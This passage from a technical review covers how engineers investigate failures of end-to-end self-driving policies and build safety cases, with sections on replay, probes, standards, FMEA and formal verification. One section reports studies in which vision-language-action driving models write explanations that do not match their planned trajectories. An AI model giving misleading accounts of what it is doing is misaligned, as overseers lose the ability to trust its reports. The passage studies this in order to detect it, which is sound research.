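Several faults could produce this log. The network may have missed the pedestrian in the dark, or detected her and expected her to stop. Its training data may have included nobody crossing away from a junction, or its reward may have penalised hard braking too heavily. An investigator can show that the policy broke the overall rule against hitting pedestrians. But the developer set no separate requirements for detection and prediction, so the investigator cannot tell from the log whether the policy fell short in one or the other.

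Before examining the network, investigators should compare its plans with the commands that reached the steering and brakes. Otherwise, they can blame or credit the network for something that other software did, as with the Bench2Drive controller that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined.

### Causal confusion

A policy that imitates human driving can learn to rely on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem for imitation learning. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains the standard example, in which the training images include the dashboard. When a driver brakes for a hazard, an indicator light comes on and stays on until the driver stops braking. A network trained on these images may learn to brake when the light is on. When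 the network drives by itself, the light is off until it brakes, so it may never start braking.

The car's own recent motion can mislead a network in the same way. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver brakes for three seconds once a minute, and a camera records ten frames a second. A policy that copies the driver's previous action is right in 598 of the 600 frames in each minute, and wrong only in the two where braking should start and end.

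*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) notes that causally confused policies have low error on recorded data but perform poorly when they act on their own. Thousands of correct stops in tests on recorded data are therefore weak evidence that a policy was reacting to the obstacles. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes attempts to prevent this problem, such as randomly hiding the car's past motion during training. After a failure, investigators can also hide the suspected cue and check whether the plan changes.

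### Correct outputs that the planner does not use

A display that shows the pedestrian in the right place does not clear the planner, which may have ignored her.

Look (2026) tested this in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* by replacing only UniAD's planner. Sixteen hand-written planners received UniAD's detected objects, predicted paths and road outlines, and drove in the HUGSIM simulator. In one scene, a car stood still 20 metres ahead. UniAD's own planner kept going and hit it after four seconds, while the best hand-written planner drove around it.

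UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenarios. In 31 of these, the best hand-written planner completed the route, and Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, so the test could not separate bad perception from bad planning. In the remaining 20, the hand-written planner hit no car but did not complete the route.

The 31 cases are good evidence against UniAD's planner, but they don't prove that perception was equally good in both runs. Once the planners choose different paths, the cameras record different images and the perception network may make different errors. The hand-written planner also started more slowly, but caution does not explain its overall advantage, which was greatest where the two planners drove at similar speeds. Look did not run the planners with the simulator's exact object positions, which would help to sort the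 other 131 cases by cause.

### Causes in the training data

A network can do exactly what it was trained to do and still fail because its training data was unsuitable. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, found that driving policies left the road more often and made less progress when all other vehicles were removed from the scene, even though an empty road should have been easier. The researchers think the policies had learned to depend on other vehicles because most of the training data showed several at once. Performance dropped less for policies trained on more data. The tested policies received vehicle positions and map data instead of camera images, so the result does not show how often camera-based policies have this weakness.

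The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 was not designed to account for jaywalkers. An engineer could find that gap by examining the design, and hazard analysis before release can be used to look for others like it. In an end-to-end policy, the equivalent gap might be too few training recordings of people pushing bicycles across roads at night, and engineers will not find that gap in the car's logs.

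### Replay with an object removed or moved

In counterfactual replay, engineers change one thing in a recording, run the policy again and compare the plans. They first check that the unchanged recording, run with the same network weights and random seed, reproduces the original plan.

Suppose a policy driving at 40 km/h fails to brake for a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. These invented results show how replay could narrow down the cause:

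| Change to the recording | Planned speed after two seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 40 km/h |
| Remove the pedestrian and bicycle | 40 km/h |
| Remove only the bicycle | 9 km/h |
| Remove a litter bin of similar size | 40 km/h |
| Move the pedestrian and bicycle a metre closer | 38 km/h |

The policy brakes for the pedestrian alone but hardly reacts to her when she has a bicycle. This shows which combination triggers the failure, but not why the network handles it badly. If removing the bin had also changed the plan, the policy might have been reacting to the editing itself.

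The comparison with an unrelated object is essential. In *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, Oh and Lee (2026) tested vision-language models that chose whether to stop, slow down or keep going in videos of accidents. Hiding an object that caused the accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding an unrelated one, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause was hidden.

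Poor editing of a replayed scene can leave clues, such as the shadow of a removed pedestrian. Replay can also miss a real cause when there are two reasons to brake. If the traffic light is red, removing the pedestrian may leave the plan unchanged even though the policy would have stopped for her at a green light. A single changed plan also doesn't show that the car would have avoided the crash, so engineers still need to run the edited scene in a closed-loop simulator.

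### Attribution maps

An attribution map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, made maps for planners that use six cameras. They divided the images into small regions, hid different combinations and measured how far the planned trajectory moved. Their method scores a set of regions $S$ as

$$F(S) = -\lambda_1\lVert \hat{y}(S)-\hat{y}\rVert + \lambda_2\lVert \hat{y}(V\setminus S)-\hat{y}\rVert$$

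where $\hat{y}$ is the original trajectory, $\hat{y}(S)$ is the trajectory when only those regions are visible, and $\hat{y}(V\setminus S)$ is the trajectory when only those regions are hidden. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the two parts. A set scores well if the planner can reproduce its plan from those regions alone and changes its plan without them.

The researchers then asked whether the maps could predict bad plans, reasoning that a planner is more fragile if it depends on a small part of what it can see. For each map, they calculated how concentrated the important regions were across all the images, how tightly those regions clustered within each image, and how unevenly they were spread across the cameras. They tested three planners, BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD, on recorded drives from nuScenes.

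Together, the three statistics had a rank correlation of about 0.30 with the distance between the planned and human trajectories. In identifying plans that would hit something, they had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of about 0.77, which means they ranked a colliding plan as riskier than a non-colliding one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The AUROC was the same on scenes the researchers had not used to fit the prediction. Simple measures of how many objects were visible and where they were did worse, at 0.55 to 0.64, so the maps added information beyond how crowded the scene was.

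The signal is real but too weak to rely on for individual plans. When the researchers flagged the riskiest 10% of plans in new scenes, they caught about 40% of the plans with the largest trajectory errors, and about 60% of the flagged plans were false alarms. The test was also open-loop, so it did not show whether the statistics predict crashes in closed-loop driving. Each map took about 3 to 21 minutes to compute, which is too slow for a warning system in a moving car.

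When engineers are looking for the cause of a particular failure, a saliency map is most useful for suggesting what to test. If it highlights a shop window instead of the pedestrian, they can edit the window and replay the scene. A bright area over the pedestrian shows that she affected the plan, but not whether she made the car slow down or swerve towards her. Hiding part of an image also creates a picture unlike any in training, so the network may react to the blank patch itself.

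### Probes

UniAD outputs the objects it tracks, but many networks do not. For those networks, engineers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one fact from the network's activations. Jeon and colleagues trained probes to predict which of 64 grid squares around the car nearby vehicles would occupy one to four seconds later. They also trained probes on the raw inputs to check how much the network's processing had added.

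The probes' signal for the area close to the car became strong only in the last second before a collision. A car at 40 km/h covers 11 metres in that time and needs more than ten metres to stop, even when braking at 6 m/s². The late signal suggests that the policies did not predict the dangerous vehicle's movement early enough. This finding is more useful than a count of collisions. But each square was 12.5 metres wide, so these probes could not distinguish a pedestrian at the kerb from one in the lane.

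A probe can find information that the planner never uses. To test for this, Jeon and colleagues changed the activations directly:

$$g' = g + \alpha\,\bar{w}$$

where $g$ is the set of activations for another vehicle, $\bar{w}$ is the direction that the probe associates with a chosen future position, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. In effect, they gave the network a different prediction of where that vehicle would go. The car's planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for a policy trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a trajectory prediction model.

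These results are good evidence that predictions of other vehicles' movements often affect the plan. They are weaker evidence that better predictions would prevent crashes, because the researchers read the new plan with another probe and did not drive the car along it. Only 34 of the 181 cases involved correcting a wrong prediction.

### Written reasoning

Investigators may still need probes even when a vision-language-action model explains its action in text, such as "stop for the pedestrian." The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a planner can produce a safe trajectory with an incomplete or misleading explanation, and tests published in 2026 support the warning.

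In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text that four models had written and had each model plan again from the same images. They reversed decisions, inserted sentences from other scenes, or deleted the text. They compared each change of meaning with a paraphrase to account for the effect of new wording alone. They also measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras.

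In AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning had about 3% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while deleting the text or replacing it with meaningless symbols had about 16%. These models seem to need some text but to be little affected by what it says. Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, was more sensitive to meaning. Rewriting its decision had 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras and moved the end of the trajectory by about two metres. That distance could determine whether the car hits a pedestrian, so the text can matter even when its effect is much smaller than that of the cameras.

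The researchers also compared stated directions with planned paths:

| Model and dataset | Path went in the stated direction |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA on DriveLM | 187 of 202 scenes |
| AutoVLA on PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 on PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 scenes |
| Alpamayo-1.5 on PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 scenes |

The two Alpamayo models did about as well as chance. The test may exaggerate their failures, because it judged direction only by the side on which the trajectory ended. A car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend could still end up to the right of its starting direction. Even so, an investigator could not safely rely on these models' text output to establish which way they planned to steer.

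Manalu and colleagues removed an object that a model had mentioned in its explanation. The model's new explanation no longer mentioned the object, but its trajectory didn't always match the new explanation. An accurate description of the scene therefore doesn't show that the text explains the action.

Better driving does not guarantee better explanations either. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) asked an annotator to compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. Trajectories often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The researchers also point out that a model can write a consistent explanation while computing its trajectory through a separate process.

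Oh and Lee found a similar problem with models trained to write what would have happened if the cause of an accident had been absent. In one model, the share of correct answers rose from 22% to 46% when the right decision was to stop, but fell from 59% to 45% when it was to keep going. Writing this reasoning made the model more cautious but did not make it better at recognizing what caused the accident.

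Although agreement between the written reasoning and the plan proves little, a contradiction shows engineers that something is wrong. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to detect such contradictions while the car is driving, which is difficult because the text describes the scene and the trajectory is a list of positions.

### Searching the training data

Engineers can search the training data for scenes that resemble the failure. They usually compare the network's activations for the failed scene with its activations for stored scenes, then watch the closest matches. For the pedestrian with a bicycle, they might find that only 40 of two million recordings are similar, and that nearly all 40 were made in daylight. They might also find that the human driver braked late in some recordings, or that annotators had labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists.

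A search like this can mislead because it relies on the network under investigation. If the network cannot distinguish someone pushing a bicycle from someone riding one, the closest matches will be full of cyclists, and the lack of examples of people pushing bicycles will be hard to spot. Engineers should therefore also search by written description, location and time of day.

Finding few similar examples in the training data suggests a cause of the failure but does not prove it. A stronger test is to train one version of the network with additional examples and another without them, then compare how they handle the scene. Engineers need to repeat both training runs with several random seeds because results vary by chance. This takes a lot of computation for a large network. The retrained version may also behave differently in other scenes, so fixing the failure is better evidence of its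 cause than of overall safety.

### Modular stacks also have opaque parts

Defenders of end-to-end driving can reply that the neural networks in a modular stack are opaque too. When one of these networks misses a pedestrian, the causal tests described above may be just as necessary. The Tempe timeline shows when each label changed, but not what in the sensor data caused the change.

Modular systems can also fail through interactions between parts. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads the planner to choose a dangerous path. In Tempe, the software kept changing the pedestrian's label and discarded her earlier positions. Each problem would have done less harm without the other, so testing either part alone could have missed the danger.

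Modular systems still have an advantage in finding the cause of a failure, even though their perception can also be hard to explain. NTSB investigators could not explain from the timeline every label that Uber's software gave the pedestrian, but they could see that it discarded her earlier positions and that Uber could change that rule. An end-to-end developer may find the same weakness through replay and probes, but will usually be less certain of the mechanism and of what else a repair will change.

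### What legally required recorders store

Replay needs far more data than the law generally requires cars to keep. Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to have event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking, seat belt use and airbag deployment. US rules specify what such recorders must store but do not require carmakers to fit them. The US standard long required five seconds of data before a crash, and a rule adopted in December 2024 extends this to 20 seconds for later models.

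UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a separate record of when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, or began an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. This record can help establish whether a human or the system was driving, but neither kind of recorder has to keep camera images, planned trajectories or network activations.

The Tempe investigation shows why these omissions matter. Volvo's standard modules recorded between 8 and 15 seconds of data, most of which duplicated measurements in Uber's log. The labels and predicted paths came from Uber's system. Without Uber's log, investigators would have known how fast the car was going but not why it failed to brake.

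A developer of an end-to-end policy should keep the exact sensor data, network version, random seed, route instruction, planned trajectories and final vehicle commands, so that engineers can recalculate the network's activations later instead of storing them. Many networks carry information forward from earlier frames, so the recording has to start early enough to reproduce that information. Six uncompressed two-megapixel cameras recording ten frames a second would produce about 11 gigabytes in 30 seconds. A car can store that much by continually overwriting old data and saving the recording after a crash or a hard stop. Compressing the images saves space, but engineers need to check that compression does not change the planned trajectories.

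### Technical cause and legal liability

Finding a technical cause does not settle who is legally responsible. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. An engineer repairing the software would focus on the pedestrian's discarded positions and the missing provision for jaywalkers, without contradicting the NTSB, because the engineer and the NTSB have different questions to answer.

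The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Neither outcome shows how much the software contributed to the crash.

Courts can also hold a company liable without identifying the faulty part of a network. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to an injury excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer will find it hard to rebut that presumption if it did not keep the data needed to reproduce the failure.

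## Building the safety case

UN Regulation No. 185 will require a safety case for any ADS. The safety case combines the criteria, test results and failure investigations into one argument that the policy is safe enough to release. Engineers in industries such as aerospace and rail have long built safety cases by assuring a system part by part. The developer of an end-to-end policy has to organise the argument another way, and most published methods for doing so are still proposals.

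### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "the car turns safely across oncoming traffic". The developer breaks this down into narrower claims until test results or other evidence can support each one directly. The developer must also argue that this evidence is enough. If the car has passed ten thousand tests, for example, the safety case must include an argument for why those tests would have exposed a dangerous policy.

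Developers often draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticisms that GSN gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. A newer approach called Assurance 2.0 tries to correct this by requiring developers to record defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) and either refute each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

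Suppose the example robotaxi service needs a safety case for turning across oncoming traffic at junctions without a green arrow. Its overall limit is $4.0 \times 10^{-8}$ deaths per hour, and the developer allots a tenth of that to these turns. Each car makes four of them an hour, an oncoming vehicle is close enough to matter in one turn in ten, and 1% of the resulting collisions are fatal. The highest acceptable collision rate is then

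$$\frac{0.1 \times 4.0 \times 10^{-8}}{4 \times 0.1 \times 0.01} = 10^{-6}$$

or one collision in a million turns with an oncoming vehicle nearby. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example. The developer could support the claim that the policy stays below this rate as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million is strict enough | Local crash records and traffic surveys | More than 1% of these collisions may be fatal |
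| The policy meets the limit in ordinary traffic | Three million randomly sampled simulated turns without a collision | Simulated drivers may brake more readily than real ones |
| The policy copes when a waiting van hides the oncoming lane | Track tests and extra simulated turns | The track tests used an oncoming car, never a motorcycle |
| The simulator is realistic enough for these turns | The same turns driven on a track and in the simulator | Nobody compared them at night in the rain |
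| The released policy is the one that was tested | Software fingerprints in every test record | The car runs a compressed copy of the network |

The claim about the simulator is a side claim in Assurance 2.0's terminology because it justifies a step in the reasoning, namely using simulated turns in place of real ones.

In the argument, the developer also has to explain why these five claims are enough, and here they are not. None of them covers a camera that fails halfway through the turn, or a pedestrian crossing the side road that the car is turning into. A reviewer can find gaps like these without looking at any test results, which is one of the main benefits of writing the argument down.

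### What the main standards cover

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera cable or a memory error that corrupts one of the network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it, and whether the people involved could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which sets how rigorous development must be. In a driverless car, no one inside can be expected to take control, so the controllability rating depends on what other road users could do.

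The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October. The draft still excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing has broken.

ISO 21448 covers poor driving by a system without faults. The standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines its subject as hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in the specification or in performance. The specification is insufficient if nobody decided what the car should do when an oncoming driver flashes their headlights, and performance is insufficient if the network mistakes a nearby motorcycle's headlight for a distant car. Most of the risk particular to an end-to-end policy falls under this standard. The 2022 edition remains in force, and its planned replacement,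 ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), was only a working draft in July.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. It covers training data, safety analysis, testing and retraining. Its drafters concluded that they could not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable level of risk, because uses of AI vary widely and the technology changes quickly, so they concentrated on principles for writing an argument specific to each project. The document also leaves out the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks, which modern end-to-end policies use.

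ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. Work on a separate technical report about applying it to automotive uses began in June 2026, according to ISO (2026). In October, ISO registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), which will set out the definitions and concepts for a series of standards.

UL 4600 covers the whole safety case. Its latest edition, the third, added autonomous trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) assumes that no human supervises the vehicle. It also covers anything else the vehicle's safety depends on, such as infrastructure and support services. In the turning example, that could include the map updates that show which junctions have a green arrow.

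UL 4600 lists topics for developers to consider but states that the lists are incomplete. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a system could conform to the standard and still be unsafe. Developers of supervised systems can use parts of it, but they must argue separately that drivers will stay attentive, because the standard does not cover that subject.

### Why the usual method breaks down

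Under ISO 26262, engineers start with a safety requirement for the whole vehicle and divide it among the components. Suppose a car needs four seconds to clear the oncoming lane. An oncoming vehicle at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in that time, so the developer of a modular stack could require perception to detect oncoming vehicles at least 80 metres away. Prediction would have to estimate their arrival time to within half a second, and planning would have to keep the car waiting whenever the estimate was below 4.5 seconds. Engineers can test each requirement separately and repeat only some of the tests after retraining one component.

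An end-to-end policy must also meet the vehicle's requirement, but it has no separate detector to which the developer could apply the 80-metre figure. According to ISO's summary, the software part of ISO 26262 moves from requirements and architecture to the design and testing of individual software units. A single network layer would be a poor choice of unit, because nobody can state what its output should be for a given image. ISO/PAS 8800 has an annex on identifying software units in neural-network systems.

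A network with intermediate outputs, such as UniAD, partly solves the problem. Its developer could apply the 80-metre requirement to the displayed objects and test whether the network meets it. But the planner does not depend on those objects alone, so meeting the requirement would support a claim about the display without proving that the car waits for oncoming traffic.

Code coverage is even less informative. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, says that complete statement coverage, in which tests execute every program statement at least once, is the norm for safety-critical software. In a hand-written planner, an untested line might contain the rule for giving way to motorcycles. A typical driving network performs the same multiplications whether the image shows a motorcycle or an empty road, so one image may execute nearly every line of its code. Whether the car waits or turns depends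 on millions of learned weights, which a reviewer cannot read line by line.

Conventional methods still apply to everything around the network. Code review can find a camera image loaded upside down or degrees confused with radians, and hardware analysis can show what happens if the computer overheats. Kapse recommends modular or hybrid designs where formal certification is mandatory. This is sensible for developers who want to use established methods, but it does not show that an end-to-end policy drives less safely.

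### Dividing the argument without components

The simplest alternative is to divide the argument by driving scenario, with separate claims for scenarios such as turning across traffic, merging and roundabouts. These claims match the tests that developers already run. However, retraining the network for one scenario can invalidate the evidence about the others. The developer must also show that the list of scenarios covers the ODD.

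An argument divided by hazard starts from what could go wrong. In the turning example, the car could pull out too soon, stop halfway across the oncoming lane, or wait so long that drivers behind it take risks. This approach helps reveal dangers that a list of manoeuvres would miss, and engineers can use it without knowing how the network works.

Claims about data concern what the policy had the chance to learn. For example, the developer might claim that the training set contains enough turns with approaching motorcycles at dusk, and that the test set contains others from different junctions. ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like a product, with its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance. Good data makes a good policy more likely, but the network may still have learned the wrong thing from it, so the safety case also needs driving tests.

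In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) combined scenarios and hazards for a driving policy that takes instructions from passengers. They studied SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives in the CARLA simulator using a camera. An instruction such as "turn left now" is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a car is approaching. They therefore listed nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing, and considered what a dangerous instruction could cause in each. They also added "safe events" to the usual hazard analysis to record what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction.

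Yu and colleagues used this analysis to write two reusable templates, called patterns. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that ignored every instruction would satisfy the first.

The study showed that engineers can fill in the patterns for one system and obtain a partial safety case. It did not establish that SimLingo is safe on a road, since the case assumes that the system runs in CARLA. One reason the researchers give for accepting safe instructions is to avoid benchmark penalty points, which don't matter to a passenger. They plan to develop patterns for ambiguous or malicious instructions and to run trials on other driving models. Anyone who adopts the patterns should take the evidence from the car's path instead of the system's text.

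Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, divided the safety argument into three life-cycle phases (requirements, testing and the period after deployment) and then into 15 stages, such as test planning and incident handling. For each stage, the developer must address the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and add a claim about how it measured each of those five. A full case would therefore contain at least 150 smaller cases.

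The researchers applied the framework to AV2.0, Wayve's end-to-end system, but presented only three parts of the case: the materials for setting requirements, the people doing the testing, and the methods used after deployment. These parts are templates that name the documents a developer should supply. To support the claim that a test manager is suitable, for example, the template lists a CV and a report confirming their qualifications and experience. These documents are useful for assessing the test manager, but not for assessing driving behavior such as whether the car gives way.

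The framework is therefore complete only in its coverage of process. A developer could fill in every worksheet and still have no good evidence about how the car handles motorcycles at dusk. The published work shows that the structure can be applied to an end-to-end developer's activities, which helps in finding missing paperwork, but it does not show that the resulting case would justify a release. Both the software to generate the diagrams and the methods to quantify confidence in the evidence are still to come. A sensible developer would use this structure for the part of the case about the organisation's work, and divide the part about the car's behaviour by scenario and hazard.

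### Failure modes and fault trees

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow. Engineers commonly rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection, and multiply the ratings to get a risk priority number:

$$RPN = S \times O \times D$$

In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) explain why this works poorly for a large network. Errors in a network's internal numbers vary in degree, unlike a cable, which is either intact or broken. Engineers also cannot trace a clear chain of causes through millions of interacting weights, and the same network behaves differently as the scene changes.

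The researchers, who work at NVIDIA, adapted the method by looking inside the network. They put together a reference design from two published models, GenAD and GAIA-2, and analysed the training data along with parts such as the trajectory planner and the component that handles text commands. They also matched the standard FMEA prompts to failures of AI, so that "incorrect value" could mean a hallucinated pedestrian. These are four of the eight failures they rated, with their scores before and after proposed safety measures:

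| Part | Failure | S | O | D | RPN before | RPN after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed denoiser | Imaginary obstacles or pedestrians | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Temporal attention | Mispredicted motion in bad weather | 9 | 7 | 4 | 252 | 63 |
| Training data | Missing newer road users, such as e-scooters | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 | 54 |
| Trajectory planner | Physically impossible manoeuvres | 10 | 5 | 3 | 150 | 50 |

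The denoiser refines noisy internal data into a prediction of the scene. Compressing it means storing its numbers with less precision so that it can run on a car's computer.

The ratings before the safety measures are expert judgements that can help a team decide what to examine first, although the most severe failure in the table has the lowest priority number. The reductions are much weaker evidence because Pitale and colleagues changed the detection rating to 1, the best possible score, for all eight failures without testing any of the measures. Some of the measures would not improve detection. Updating the training data, for instance, should make failures with e-scooters rarer, which would lower the occurrence rating instead.

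HySAFE-AI demonstrated that engineers can complete an FMEA for an end-to-end design if they know its internal structure. It proposed, but did not demonstrate, that the measures would reduce the risk. A carmaker that buys a driving policy from a supplier may not have access to that structure. It would then have to get the analysis from the supplier or analyze the network as a single component.

Fault tree analysis instead works backward from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. A collision during the turn might happen only if the policy chooses too small a gap and the oncoming driver fails to avoid the car. If the policy does this once in 10,000 turns and the other driver fails once in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one collision in a million turns, which just meets the limit.

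That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a fifth of the policy's errors happen in heavy rain, when the other driver fails one time in ten. The collision rate becomes

$$10^{-4} \times (0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.01) = 2.8 \times 10^{-6}$$

or nearly three times the limit. Traditional fault trees would show the whole network as a single event. Pitale and colleagues add branches for errors inside it, and use separate monitors so that one error is no longer enough to cause an accident. The same question about independence applies to those monitors, especially if they use the same cameras as the policy.

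### How far formal verification reaches

Testing can show that a network behaved correctly on the images it received, while formal verification aims to prove that it behaves correctly on every input in a defined set. A developer could take one image of an approaching motorcycle and try to prove that the car would still wait to turn if every pixel became up to 1% brighter or darker. A verifier either proves this, finds an altered image that makes the car turn, or runs out of time.

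Many verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network could produce, but these ranges quickly become too wide. For example, if a network subtracts a value between 0 and 1 from a copy of that value, the result is always zero. A method that uses only the two ranges will instead give a range from −1 to 1. Verifiers tighten these estimates by tracking how values are related and by splitting hard problems into smaller cases. Splitting on just 30 neurons that can each be on or off could produce more than a billion cases.

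*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that the field now uses to compare its verification tools. The networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, and most have a few million or fewer. The largest is an image classifier, for which the organisers set only 18 problems with an average time limit of 20 minutes. GAIA-2, one of the models behind HySAFE-AI's reference design, has 8.4 billion parameters. The largest network that the tools verified may be smaller than the largest in the competition, because a tool can attempt a problem and fail to solve it.

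Progress could be quick. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build the tool that came second, and it took them two months. But faster tools would not settle what to prove. A proof about one image of a motorcycle does not cover images of other motorcycles, and nobody can write a mathematical definition of every image that contains one. A proof can also fail to hold on the car's computer, because verifiers often assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues had to write special rules for cases where rounding could change the answer.

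Formal verification therefore cannot currently prove that a large end-to-end policy turns safely across traffic. It is more useful for small components whose inputs are a few well-defined numbers. Ladner and colleagues note that CORA, a competing tool, can also analyse whether a network controlling a car keeps a safe distance over a set period. A developer could use such tools on a simple component that checks the gap before the car turns, but would still need other evidence that the component receives the right distance and speed.

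### How an assessor attacks the case

An assessor's job is to look for reasons the top claim might be false. In *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, Wagner (2026) writes that methods for doing this are less mature than methods for writing safety cases. Wagner's approach compares the argument with safety cases that other experts have already reviewed, then examines the quality of the evidence. Wagner used it on cases from several developers while their systems were still in development, when developers can still fix gaps cheaply. A comparison with earlier cases may miss a danger that none of them covered, so the assessor also has to try to refute the case directly.

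Untested assumptions are a good place for the assessor to start, particularly those used in a calculation. The turning example assumes that 1% of collisions are fatal. If the true figure is 3%, perhaps because many of the victims ride motorcycles, the developer needs nine million simulated turns without a collision instead of three million. The assessor should ask where each number came from and how far it could change before the claim failed. The same questions apply to assumptions about other people, such as how readily simulated drivers brake for the robotaxi.

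Some evidence may also come from an older model than the one being released. For example, a developer might run track tests in March, retrain the network in May and run simulations in June. The assessor can detect this by comparing the cryptographic fingerprint of the network's weights in each test record with the fingerprint of the release version. The fingerprint should also cover the software that prepares the images and executes the plan. If the car will run a compressed copy of the tested network, the assessor should treat the copy as a different model until tests show that it drives the same way.

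Test data that leaked into training makes a policy look better than it is. Suppose a policy fails 3% of new scenes but only 0.2% of scenes it has trained on. If half of the test scenes leaked, its reported failure rate will be 1.6%, a little over half the true rate. Removing identical files is not enough, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same image. Developers should keep all data from a drive, and preferably all data from a junction, in either the training set or the test set. They should also check whether reconstructed simulator scenes came from training recordings.

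Test data can leak into development even if no test scenes are copied into the training set. If engineers choose between 50 versions of a policy by their scores on the same test, the highest score may be partly due to luck on those scenes. The assessor can counter this by testing the chosen version on scenes the developer has never seen.

Finally, the assessor should ask how confident the developer is in the whole case. If each of the five claims about turning has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%. To be 95% confident in all of them, the developer needs about 99% confidence in each. For the claim about ordinary traffic, this higher confidence raises the required number of collision-free simulated turns from three million to 4.6 million.

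Some claims have no such calculation behind them. A developer who has never compared the simulator with real turns on a wet night has no basis for putting a probability on its realism there, and a made-up 99% would hide the doubt. It would be better to record the claim as unsupported and have the robotaxis avoid these turns on wet nights until someone has run the comparison.

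## Adding independent checks while the car drives

Developers can guard against the network's remaining errors with a runtime check, usually a much smaller program that inspects each trajectory before the car follows it. The network generates a trajectory several times a second, and the check accepts it, changes it (for instance by capping the speed), or replaces it with another manoeuvre, usually braking.

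Developers have to decide where to put the check. If it inspects only the trajectory, a controller that later alters the steering can steer the car off the path that was checked, as Bench2Drive's controller could. A check on the final steering and brake commands avoids this, but it has to predict where those commands will take the car. Guan and colleagues describe a third option, including the check in training so that the network learns to plan within the check's limits. They warn that such a check may be harder to certify.

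### The following distance, step by step

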